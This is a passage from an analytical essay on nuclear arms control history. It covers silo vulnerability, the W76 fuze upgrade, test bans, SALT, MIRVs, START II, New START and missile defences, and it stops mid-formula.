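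The other side was hardening its silos too. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) gives an example in which a moderately accurate missile seriously threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one built for 2,000. By Hafemeister's formula, that increase in hardness would reduce a kill probability of 90 per cent to about 48 per cent.

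Leitenberg concludes that the United States lost much of its ability to destroy Soviet missiles from the mid-1970s, because the Soviet Union had strengthened its silos and added many warheads. Some American silos were by then at risk too, though he thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated the likely losses. Nobody knew how accurate or reliable missiles would be when hundreds flew at once, or whether the country under attack would launch its own before they arrived. The threat to Soviet silos therefore fell and the threat to American silos rose while American megatonnage kept falling, so total megatonnage was no guide to how vulnerable either side's silos were.

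Wohlstetter argued that no single trait, such as speed or accuracy, is destabilizing by itself. By that reasoning, the two sides should not necessarily have wished for inaccurate missiles and large bombs. Research on the hydrogen bomb also made medium-sized bombs lighter and cheaper, although its early supporters and opponents had both expected it to produce only enormous weapons. These medium-sized bombs were easier to put on missiles that could survive an attack, including those hidden in submarines.

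### A better fuze

In 2009 the US Navy began to receive refurbished W76 warheads with a new fuze, the device that sets off the explosion. The W76, carried on Trident II submarine missiles, is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal. In *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) calculated that the new fuze roughly tripled the warhead's power to destroy missile silos. The yield remained 100 kilotons (100,000 tons of TNT), the missile became no more accurate, and the Navy needed no additional warheads.

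An explosion anywhere inside a dome-shaped space over a silo will destroy the silo. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far would pass over the silo and explode beyond the dome. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. A warhead that is too high at that point will overshoot, so the fuze sets it off while it is still inside the dome. Aiming slightly beyond the silo also brings most of the warheads that would have fallen short through the dome.

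About half the old warheads would have exploded close enough to destroy a silo built to withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch of pressure. Kristensen and his colleagues estimated that a warhead with the new fuze would have an 86 per cent chance of destroying such a silo, about the same as the chance that at least one of three old warheads would succeed. They counted 136 Russian missile silos and 506 of the refurbished warheads on American submarines, so aiming two warheads at each silo would use 272. If every missile worked, about 3 silos would survive, compared with 34 if each warhead had a one-half chance of destroying its target.

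The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, says in its fact sheet *W76-1 Life Extension Program* that the refurbished warhead "does not provide new military capabilities". Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reports evidence that is hard to reconcile with this claim. In budget documents, the Defense Department credited the warhead's new fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". George Nanos, the admiral in charge of the Navy's missile programme, had already explained in 1997 that a new fuze would let the W76 threaten such targets.

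In the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*, six Russian experts replied to the article, and most were calm. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, said that the W76 was too light to use against silos and that the United States had better weapons for that. His first claim is doubtful, because with Trident's aiming error of about 100 metres, a 100-kiloton warhead has twice the lethality of Hafemeister's 750-kiloton SS-18 warhead. His second is stronger, because American submarines already carried 384 larger warheads that could destroy silos, enough to aim two at each Russian silo. Kristensen and his colleagues also conceded that Russian officers must already have expected to lose their silos to American land-based missiles. The new fuze mostly freed those other weapons for use elsewhere.

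Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms-control scholar, pointed out that Moscow was about to put new heavy missiles, each with ten warheads, into the same vulnerable silos, and inferred that it was not particularly worried. He may be right, but he acknowledged that those missiles would also make the silos more attractive targets. Alexander Yermakov noted that Russia would still have its submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which is the best reason to doubt that the fuze made a first strike much more tempting.

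The effect on Russian warning time is more worrying. Submarines can fire from much closer than land-based missiles, and Kristensen and his colleagues estimated that Russia, which had no working warning satellites, would have 15 minutes or less to respond. They feared that its leaders might let lower commanders launch weapons without further orders, and one of the six Russians, Dmitry Stefanovich, agreed that this could happen. Another, Alexander Antonov, recommended keeping more submarines at sea and placing bombers on 20-minute alert, and suggested that Russia might eventually have to exceed its treaty limit on warheads. The replies do not show that Moscow adopted any of these proposals because of the fuze, but they are the reactions one would look for if an improvement in one side's weapons had made crises more dangerous and the arms race harder to stop.

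In testimony to Congress on the Navy's missile programmes, Wolfe (2026) called the submarine force the most survivable part of the American arsenal and said that Trident carries more than two-thirds of the country's deployed warheads. Schelling's ideal was a retaliatory force that could survive a disarming strike but not carry one out. Trident submarines meet the first requirement very well, but the fuze has made them more capable of a disarming strike.

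A ban on nuclear explosions could not have slowed this work, because the NNSA tests its refurbished warheads on missile flights, with instruments in place of the nuclear explosive. A limit on missile flight tests might have slowed it. Accuracy may even make the nuclear explosive unnecessary for some attacks. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) calculated how close a conventional bomb that burrows into the ground would have to explode to disable a missile in its silo.

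### What more testing might teach

Public opposition to nuclear tests in the 1950s was largely about fallout. Fallout suits retaliation better than attack, as Schelling had argued about "dirty" bombs. Tests that led to cleaner bombs could therefore make a war less terrible while slightly weakening the threat of retaliation that prevents it. Neither effect justified continuing to test in the open air, because the fallout harmed people whether or not a war came.

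Schelling complained in 1960 that there had been almost no public discussion of whether further tests would make the two sides' forces more stable. He thought the answer "by no means obvious". Tests might produce retaliatory weapons that were better protected, easier to control and less prone to accidents, or better weapons for a first strike. Governments also used tests to learn what an explosion does to a target. If neither side could explode a large bomb near a real silo, neither could be confident that its missiles would destroy the other's. But such tests might also show how to build stronger silos or defend them against incoming missiles.

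Two decades later, Hafemeister found that the ban on above-ground tests had one stabilizing effect, because it prevented countries from rehearsing a first strike. The dust and radiation from one explosion may wreck the next warhead on its way to the same silo, so an attack on hundreds of silos depends on timing that no one has tested. This uncertainty is worse for an attacker, who has to destroy nearly every target, than for a country retaliating against cities, which needs only some of its weapons to work.

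### The halt of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. Schelling counted this halt as tacit arms control, since it had no signed agreement and no inspectors. He saw the same kind of restraint when patrolling bombers did not cross certain lines, and when each side chose not to jam the other's military communications.

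His case for simple tacit limits drew on small wars, where the limits that hold are usually all-or-nothing or follow an obvious line such as a coast or a border. If, instead of stopping all tests, each superpower had chosen which yields, altitudes and places to avoid, the two would probably not have chosen the same limits, or even limits that both considered equivalent. After each ambiguous explosion, one side would then have had to ask whether the other had broken the understanding or interpreted it differently.

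The halt in testing lasted nearly three years. The United States declared itself free to resume from the beginning of 1960 but did not, and France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb that February. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

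Schelling had expected a simple halt to last longer than a selective one. The halt collapsed within a year of his article, but that does not prove him wrong, because there was no selective halt to compare it with. The collapse does show that simplicity alone can do little to keep a halt in place. Everyone knew at once that the halt was over, but it had lasted only as long as both governments wanted it to. It also put no limit on preparations, so a government that secretly got ready to test could gain a head start of some months.

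In public, negotiators for a written ban on all tests argued mainly over the number of on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons for limits on AI, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year while Washington wanted seven. Other disagreements remained, including over how inspections would work. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and an inspector sent to find out might also spy. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology.

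The uncertainty was real, and a new discovery could suddenly increase it. Between two rounds of talks, someone realised that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, would produce a much weaker seismic signal. Schelling warned that negotiators should always expect such discoveries. How useful decoupling would be depended on the rock, the size of the cavity and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban could assume that all these conditions would favour a cheater, while supporters could assume they would not.

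The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without sending inspectors. This was the kind of obvious limit that Schelling had recommended, and none of the three governments tested above ground again. But both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so it did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the development of weapons.

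### Why a narrower limit looks less fair

Americans argued more over whether to ban only small tests than over whether to ban all tests. Schelling took this as an example of how narrowing a measure exposes its bias: a partial ban disadvantages the side that had planned more of the tests it forbids. He thought the principle that biases cancel out in a large package was "probably" sound mathematically.

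Suppose a measure is worth one point to each side but also shifts three points from one side to the other, leaving the losing side two points worse off. If 16 such measures are combined, each as likely to favour one side as the other, the shared gain is 16 points for each side. The net shift typically grows only with the square root of the number of measures, to about 12 points, so even the less fortunate side usually gains about four points overall.

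This works only if the biases favor different sides. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than the United States, so Washington would have learned more than Moscow from almost any inspection. Adding more inspections to the package would have increased that bias.

An all-or-nothing ban is also biased, because it tends to favour the country that has already learned most from testing. Schelling thought the ban was appealing partly because this bias was arbitrary. It came from the circumstances, and neither side had designed it to hurt the other.

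### 150 kilotons, and zero

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, a limit that required much finer distinctions. They had to tell a permitted explosion of 140 kilotons from a forbidden one of 160 by the shaking of the ground, which depends on the local rock as well as the size of the bomb. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought that the American method overestimated Soviet yields. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

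The 150-kiloton limit would have done little to protect silos even if nobody had disputed it. It applied to tests, not to the weapons either country kept, and a warhead could destroy a silo without exceeding 150 kilotons. By the lethality formula, a 150-kiloton warhead with an aiming error of about 160 metres is as dangerous to a silo as Hafemeister's 750-kiloton warhead with an error of 280 metres. Trident missiles have since achieved a smaller error than the 160 metres required.

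The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went back to the simplest limit, a ban on all nuclear explosions. By then, scientists from many countries had spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect them. The treaty has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear weapon. For the major powers, the ban has been largely a form of tacit arms control.

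That restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing to test. In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a small secret test in 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such work. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a test at the time.

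Even a ban on all tests can't be fully verified, because very small explosions can't be detected reliably. The effect of a general return to testing on the military balance is as hard to predict as it was in 1960. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China about 45, so China would probably have more to learn. What it chose to test would determine whether it learned to build safer retaliatory weapons or better first-strike weapons.

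## Launcher ceilings and multiple warheads, from SALT I to New START

Schelling assumed one warhead per missile in his missile arithmetic, so a ceiling on missiles also limited how many warheads an attacker could fire. But by May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first such ceiling, the United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and send each to its own target.

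### What the 1972 agreement froze

The Interim Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, and was meant to last five years. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it together with the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines, which each side could count by satellite.

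According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and was building no more, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Neither could start any new silos. Each could add missile tubes on submarines if it retired older missiles in exchange, with the United States going from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. The two governments also agreed not to convert light-missile silos to hold modern heavy missiles, and not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent.

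Within those limits, either side could replace its missiles with better ones. The agreement did not cover bombers. It also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, as Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* pointed out.

Warhead numbers then grew quickly. According to Pentagon figures posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had 5,700 strategic warheads in mid-1972 and the Soviet Union had 2,500. By January 1981 they had 9,000 and 7,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the Soviet total reached about 11,500 in 1989.

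The number of launchers hardly changed while the number of warheads grew. By July 1975, 550 of the 1,054 American land-based missiles were Minuteman IIIs, which carried up to three warheads each, so the 1,054 silos held about 2,150 warheads. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) reports from Soviet archives that the main Soviet land-based force stayed at about 1,400 missiles from 1976 to 1990. In the mid-1970s, that force was gaining about 500 warheads a year.

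### Three warheads, then ten

Suppose that each side has 400 missiles in silos, the most a treaty allows, and that a warhead has a one-half chance of destroying its target. By the survivor formula, an attacker must fire 800 warheads, two at each silo, to leave the other side with 100 missiles. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 400 more missiles than the treaty allows and would have to hide them. With three per missile, it needs only 267 missiles, so it can stay within the ceiling and still have 133 missiles, with 399 warheads, to threaten the other side's cities.

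The surviving missiles would also carry three warheads each, so 100 of them could do far more damage than 100 single-warhead missiles. The effect on deterrence therefore depends on how many warheads survive. The table covers the case where the attacker fires all his warheads, spread evenly over the 400 silos.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles surviving (kill probability 0.5) | Warheads on them | Missiles surviving (kill probability 0.7) | Warheads on them |
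|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 36 | 72 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 11 | 32 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At a kill probability of one half, adding a second warhead to every missile does not change the number of warheads left to retaliate, and adding a third warhead reduces that number by only a quarter. If 100 surviving warheads are enough to deter, a first strike still fails with three warheads per missile. When the kill probability is above one half, each additional warhead per missile reduces the number left to retaliate. MIRVs are therefore much more dangerous when they are accurate, and the 1972 agreement did not limit accuracy either.

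A missile with many warheads is also a more valuable target. An attacker who fires two warheads at a single-warhead missile can destroy at most one warhead, so he uses up more than he destroys. The same two warheads can destroy ten if he fires them at a ten-warhead missile.

Limiting warheads instead of launchers would therefore not have been enough. Suppose each side may have 1,000 warheads, and each warhead has a one-half chance of destroying the silo it is fired at. If every warhead is on its own missile, an attacker who fires one at each silo destroys 500 missiles on average and has no warheads left. If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, the attacker can fire two warheads at each silo using only 20 missiles. This destroys 75 of the 100 missiles on average, leaving the victim with 250 warheads and the attacker with 800.

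### How accurate the Soviet missiles were

By the late 1970s American analysts were applying this calculation to actual Soviet and American forces. They often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own, each with ten warheads, which was enough for two warheads per American silo. Critics of arms control called the coming years a "window of vulnerability". They feared that a president left with bombers and submarine missiles, which were then too inaccurate to use against silos, would not dare to retaliate against Soviet cities while the Soviet Union still had over a thousand missiles to fire back.

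Podvig found that these estimates greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. American intelligence put the aiming error of the improved missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 metres, but in flight tests it was about 400. The Soviet figure for the ten-warhead SS-18 was 370 metres. With that error, Hafemeister's formula and his figure for the strength of a Minuteman silo give one of the missile's half-megaton warheads a 36 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two a 60 per cent chance. With an error of 250 metres, the chances would have been 63 and 86 per cent. If two warheads had been aimed at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos, about 400 missiles would have survived with the larger error and about 140 with the smaller. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force in 1991 barely had the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

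The documents also suggest why the Soviet Union wanted so many warheads. In a dispute around 1970 that participants called the "small civil war", Soviet officials had to decide whether to keep vulnerable missiles that were useful only for striking first or build a force that could retaliate. They chose to put MIRVs in stronger silos, mainly so that more warheads would survive an attack. They built three types of missile at once, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. Many officials and outside experts in Washington saw the result as a first-strike force. Their fear was reasonable, because MIRVs bought for retaliation can also be fired first, and the treaty gave no information on their accuracy.

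Even accurate Soviet missiles would not have disarmed the United States. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that US bombers and submarines alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value. Calculations about silos cover only one part of the American force, although silo-based missiles made up a much larger part of the Soviet force.

### Why the agreement left MIRVs out

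Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 agreement as Nixon's national security adviser, explained why the administration went ahead with MIRVs in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, March 1983). President Johnson had decided to develop them, and Nixon's administration made that decision irrevocable. During the Vietnam War, it did not want to give up the one funded programme that could offset the Soviet buildup. It also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. Kissinger added that the Soviets had ignored American hints about discussing a ban.

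In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Krepon is sceptical about the hints and asks why anyone would merely hint at so important a subject. He reports that the United States did offer a ban, but on terms it expected Moscow to refuse, including inspections at anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars. In July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo describing the danger to American missiles if the Soviet Union followed with MIRVs of its own. So it is hard to take at face value his 1974 remark that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world". *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that he and Nixon were gambling on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have them.

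The opportunity for a simple ban on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) was brief. Satellite images show silos but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone, so a ban would have had to rest largely on flight tests, which other countries can observe. It would have been much easier to trust before either side had finished testing. By 1972 the United States had finished, and the Soviet Union had good reason to reject a ban that left only the Americans knowing how to build MIRVs.

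### Whether SALT made the race worse

Gavin argues that both sides accepted the 1972 limits on quantity and then began a far more expensive and arguably more destabilizing race in quality. The United States then spent enormous sums on the ten-warhead, land-based MX missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile, and other weapons whose accuracy, speed or stealth undermined stability.

The best reply is that the race in quality was already under way. According to Norris and Cochran's chronology, the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with MIRVed Poseidon missiles sailed in March 1971. Without the agreement, the same technology might well have arrived on a larger number of missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet land-based force grew from about 1,000 missiles to about 1,500 during the talks, or about 200 a year.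 The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to defend the agreement, pointed out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. On that view, the United States gave up nothing to stop a Soviet buildup it was not going to match.

This reply assumes that the Soviet buildup would have continued. Even according to the notes, Moscow may not have intended to build more. Podvig found that internal factors, and not necessarily arms control, limited the size of the Soviet programme. The cost of converting silos was apparently the main constraint on deploying the new missiles. Nobody can say how many missiles the freeze prevented, and it may have been very few.

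The reply also leaves out one harm, which is that freezing the number of silos limits the number of targets an attacker must hit. A government that fears for its land-based missiles could otherwise build more silos, forcing the attacker to use perhaps two more warheads on each. The agreement banned both building new silos and moving existing ones. Washington also announced that it would consider mobile land-based missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims, because they are hard to count. Both sides could still strengthen their silos or rely more on submarines. But the agreement prohibited one of the obvious defences against MIRVs, and Washington tried to prevent another, while neither the agreement nor Washington's announcement limited the MIRVs themselves.

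Gavin also describes a weapon that met American criteria and still caused a crisis. Soviet generals who disliked the 1972 agreements pressed Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. It was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, as American negotiators had been recommending. Soviet officials could say it fitted the arms-control process, but Western Europeans saw a new threat to their cities, and NATO deployed its own missiles in response.

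Gallagher recalls in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that SALT provoked a backlash in the United States instead of building support for further limits. Critics such as the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish pressure group, accused Moscow of using the agreements to make the West complacent while Soviet forces pulled ahead. The successor treaty, SALT II, signed in 1979, at least counted MIRVs. It allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would respect it. In 1985 the US Navy retired a missile submarine to stay within the MIRV limit, but President Reagan abandoned the limits the next year.

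### Fewer missiles, more warheads for each

In a speech at Eureka College in May 1982, Reagan proposed deep cuts that would count warheads. In Time, Kissinger called the proposal a brave first attempt that would almost surely make matters worse. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union would have about 5,000 land-based warheads to aim at 1,054 American launchers, or fewer than five for each. Reagan's proposal would allow each side 2,500 warheads on at most 400 launchers, or more than six warheads for each launcher on the other side. If each warhead had a one-half chance of destroying its target, the survivor formula implies that an attack with every Soviet warhead would leave about 41 American missiles under SALT II and five or six under Reagan's proposal. His proposal would also have cut the American submarine fleet from the 42 boats that SALT permitted to 15 or fewer, with at most ten at sea.

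Kissinger concluded that the only adequate solution was to eliminate multiple warheads within about ten years. He suggested a ceiling of perhaps 500 missiles a side, each with one warhead and some of them mobile. He wanted the ceiling set at the lowest level at which inspectors would be sure to detect any violation big enough to matter. He also wanted a limit on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, to keep either side from building enormous single warheads. Submarine missiles would follow over about 15 years. If Moscow refused, he thought the United States should make the change alone, building as many single-warhead missiles as it needed to survive an attack by the Soviet force.

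This last part of the plan is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on an agreement. A country that replaces one ten-warhead missile with ten single-warhead missiles gives its rival ten targets instead of one, and gains no new ability to strike first. But Kissinger went too far when he wrote in Time that the scheme would "conclusively end the danger of a first strike". If each side had 500 missiles in silos and the kill probability were 0.5, 250 would survive an attack by an equal force, and a cheater would need 700 hidden missiles to reduce the survivors to 100. At a kill probability of 0.9, an attacker could do that without cheating, using 444 of its permitted 500. It would then have only 56 missiles left against the victim's 100, which is a poor result for the attacker, but when accuracy is high the plan's safety would depend on the mobile missiles.

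In April 1983, a few weeks after Kissinger's essay, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reached a similar conclusion. Reagan had appointed it in January, under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, to decide what to do about the MX missile, which still had no acceptable basing plan. The Scowcroft Commission recommended starting to design a small single-warhead missile, which could be ready in the early 1990s, and putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. Reagan endorsed both ideas in a statement on 19 April (Reagan Library).

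Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* (1983) quotes the Commission's objection that treating a Soviet SS-18 and a small single-warhead missile as equal, as a launcher count does, would be "destabilizing in the extreme". An SS-18 carries ten warheads, so under a launcher ceiling, a government that chooses the small missile has nine fewer warheads for each SS-18 its rival keeps. The ceiling therefore encourages both sides to build the largest missiles they can, which are also the best targets.

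By the same reasoning, the MX was a bad idea. A hundred of them would put 1,000 warheads in 100 silos whose positions Moscow knew, and 20 SS-18s could aim two warheads at each silo. Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report a shrewd political package that offered something to several constituencies, and he was probably right. There was, however, a bargaining argument for the MX. Kissinger suggested postponing it if the Soviet Union agreed to destroy its SS-18s, and abandoning it once they were gone. He also asked why a Soviet ability to destroy silos was considered compatible with stability when a smaller American one was not. Neither is compatible with stability, and giving both sides the ability makes each more nervous about waiting to launch.

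Another idea was to make the rules favour small missiles. A letter to Scowcroft from September 1983, also in the Reagan Library, proposed a "build-down", in which each side would have to destroy old warheads whenever it added new ones. A side might have to destroy three old warheads for each new one it put on a MIRVed land-based missile. Reagan adopted a version of the build-down that October, but the Soviet Union broke off the talks before the end of the year.

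The Air Force deployed 50 MX missiles, all in silos. The small missile, which became known as Midgetman, was still in development when the Cold War ended. President George H. W. Bush spared it from the cuts he announced in September 1991, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Decides to Spare Midgetman; Missile Development to Continue* credited Scowcroft, by then Bush's national security adviser. Bush cancelled the missile four months later. The Soviet Union had built a missile much like the one the Commission wanted. Podvig's figures show that by 1990 it had 288 Topols, mobile missiles with one warhead each, in service alongside several hundred missiles with MIRVs.

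### The freeze

Many Americans wanted a simpler agreement, and the nuclear freeze movement called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of negotiating a freeze. A freeze would have been far broader than SALT because it would have limited the quality of weapons as well as their number.

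Kissinger objected in Time that a nuclear freeze would perpetuate a precarious balance, since both sides already had far more warheads than silos to aim at. Kahn thought that a freeze would make an apparent Soviet superiority permanent, that nobody could verify it reliably, and that it would remove the incentive to negotiate anything better. His main argument was that much of the coming technology was beneficial. He pointed out that the change from bombers to missiles in the 1960s had made the world safer, because missiles were then less vulnerable and less prone to accidents.

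Kahn is right about technology, and a freeze in 1983 would have stopped both Midgetman and the Topol. But according to the archives, the Soviet Union did not yet have the ability to destroy American silos, which weakens the claim that a freeze would have preserved it. Moscow did not decide to develop its missiles with an aiming error of about 220 metres until 1983, and they entered service in 1988. By Hafemeister's formula, one warhead from the new SS-18 had an 83 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, compared with 36 per cent for the older version. A freeze on flight tests might have kept the American silos considerably safer than they became.

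The freeze would have done less for the Soviet side. About 40 per cent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch in 1985, and they would have remained exposed to the American missiles already deployed. Verification would also have been uneven, because other countries can observe missile flights but cannot easily see warheads being made in a factory. A ban on flight tests alone would have been easier to check and kept much of the freeze's benefit, though it would still have stopped the Topol.

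### START II

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, cut both arsenals and counted warheads, but it did not ban MIRVs. That September Bush proposed removing them from all land-based missiles. He said this "would take away the single most unstable part of our nuclear arsenals", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. In January 1993 he and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It would have let each side keep up to 3,500 strategic warheads, including up to 1,750 on submarines, whose missiles could still carry several each.

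This rule was far better for stability than a launcher ceiling. It would have eliminated the weapons that were both the most useful for a first strike and the most valuable targets for one, while allowing MIRVs at sea, where an attacker would have the most trouble finding them. But it suited the United States better than Russia, because it banned Russia's best missiles and most American MIRVs were on submarines. To reach the permitted total, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles at a time when it could barely pay its army.

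The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament waited until 2000 and made its approval conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, one day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, so the ban on land-based MIRVs never took effect.

The United States acted alone, and by 2014 it had reduced its remaining Minuteman missiles to one warhead each. It keeps about 400 of them deployed, so an attacker who fired two warheads at each would use 800 warheads to destroy at most 400. Russia continued to build land-based missiles with MIRVs, so its own silos are still worth attacking. Kissinger had argued that one side could usefully make this change without the other, and the change has made American silos less worthwhile targets, though it has not persuaded Russia to follow.

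### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. It counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, which inspectors could check by visiting a base and choosing a missile to examine. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

New START limited both launchers and warheads, which closed the gap that SALT had left. With 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, a side would average just over two warheads per launcher. But each side could distribute its warheads as it chose, so Russia could keep ten on a heavy missile in a silo. The treaty also didn't require either side to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles. The United States could in principle add 800 warheads to its 400 land-based Minuteman missiles without building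 new ones, because a Minuteman built for three warheads can carry two more if it now carries one. Adding them would take long enough for inspectors to notice, if inspections were taking place.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a hollow shell from then until it expired in February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump let the treaty lapse and called for a new and better one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This kind of tacit arms control is poorly suited to a limit such as 1,550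 warheads because, without inspectors, neither side can easily see whether a missile has one warhead or three, whereas everyone can see a nuclear test.

China, which was never a party to New START, is the main reason many American strategists no longer want the treaty's ceiling. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, about three times as many as in 2020, and will have over 1,000 by 2030. China has also built at least 300 new missile silos. Aiming two American warheads at each silo would take 600, nearly two-fifths of the New START limit, and leave fewer to aim at Russia.

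Whether the United States needs those 600 warheads depends on what it wants them for. To deter a Chinese attack, it needs enough weapons that would survive one, and its submarines already provide many of those. It needs more if it wants the ability to destroy Chinese missiles in their silos. That ability might limit the damage in a war, but it would also give China a reason to fire early or build still more silos.

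### A treaty without a ceiling

Albertson, writing for the Atlantic Council in March 2026, proposes a new treaty between the United States and Russia in which numerical limits would be higher than before or "wholly unnecessary". Its main purpose would be to prevent damaging misperceptions while the United States responds to China. Each side would report its entire nuclear arsenal, including the shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover, and inspectors would visit warhead stores to check these reports. The treaty would cover new kinds of Russian long-range weapon and last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could withdraw if China's arsenal grew too much, and Russia could withdraw if American missile defences did.

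The proposal has support in Schelling's point that two sides may stop at a modest number of missiles if they can count each other's. It also avoids the argument over numbers that Albertson expects to be the main obstacle to agreement. He thinks China will probably refuse to join for now, and suggests a separate, less detailed exchange of information among the five long-established nuclear powers.

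A treaty that provides information without setting a ceiling can calm only exaggerated fears. Warheads that the United States adds because of China can also hit Russia, so an accurate inspection report of 500 more would still worry Russia. If Russia responded by adding its own, the treaty would document the arms race but not slow it. With even a high ceiling, each side would know where the other had agreed to stop. Without one, the case for the treaty rests on the hope that better information would lead both governments to build fewer weapons.

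The Soviet buildup of the 1970s only partly supports the hope that sharing information can restrain an arms buildup. American fears were exaggerated, and better information might have saved both sides a good deal of money. But American intelligence already knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had. It misjudged their accuracy, the strength of their silos and the Soviet Union's reasons for building them. Lists of warheads and visits to storage sites would not have corrected those errors. New START provided for the two sides to exchange recorded data from up to five missile test flights a year. A treaty meant to prevent the same errors would need at least that much.

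## The limit on missile defences

In May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day that they froze the number of missile launchers. The treaty limited the interceptor missiles each side could build to shoot down the other's missiles. Although a working interceptor kills nobody and may save a city, American analysts had come to believe that some defences made war more likely, because a country that can shoot down retaliating missiles has less to fear from starting a war.

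### Defending missiles and defending cities

Suppose an attacker fires one warhead at each of 200 single-warhead missiles, with a kill probability of 0.8. It destroys 160 and leaves 40. If the victim has a defence that stops half the incoming warheads, only 100 get through. They destroy 80 missiles, and 120 survive. If the attacker instead has this defence around its cities, the victim again has 40 missiles left, but only 20 of their warheads get through.

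The same interceptors can therefore triple the retaliation or halve it. With N missiles on the victim's side, a kill probability of p, a defence of those missiles that stops a fraction m of the attack, and a defence of the attacker's cities that stops a fraction c of the retaliation,

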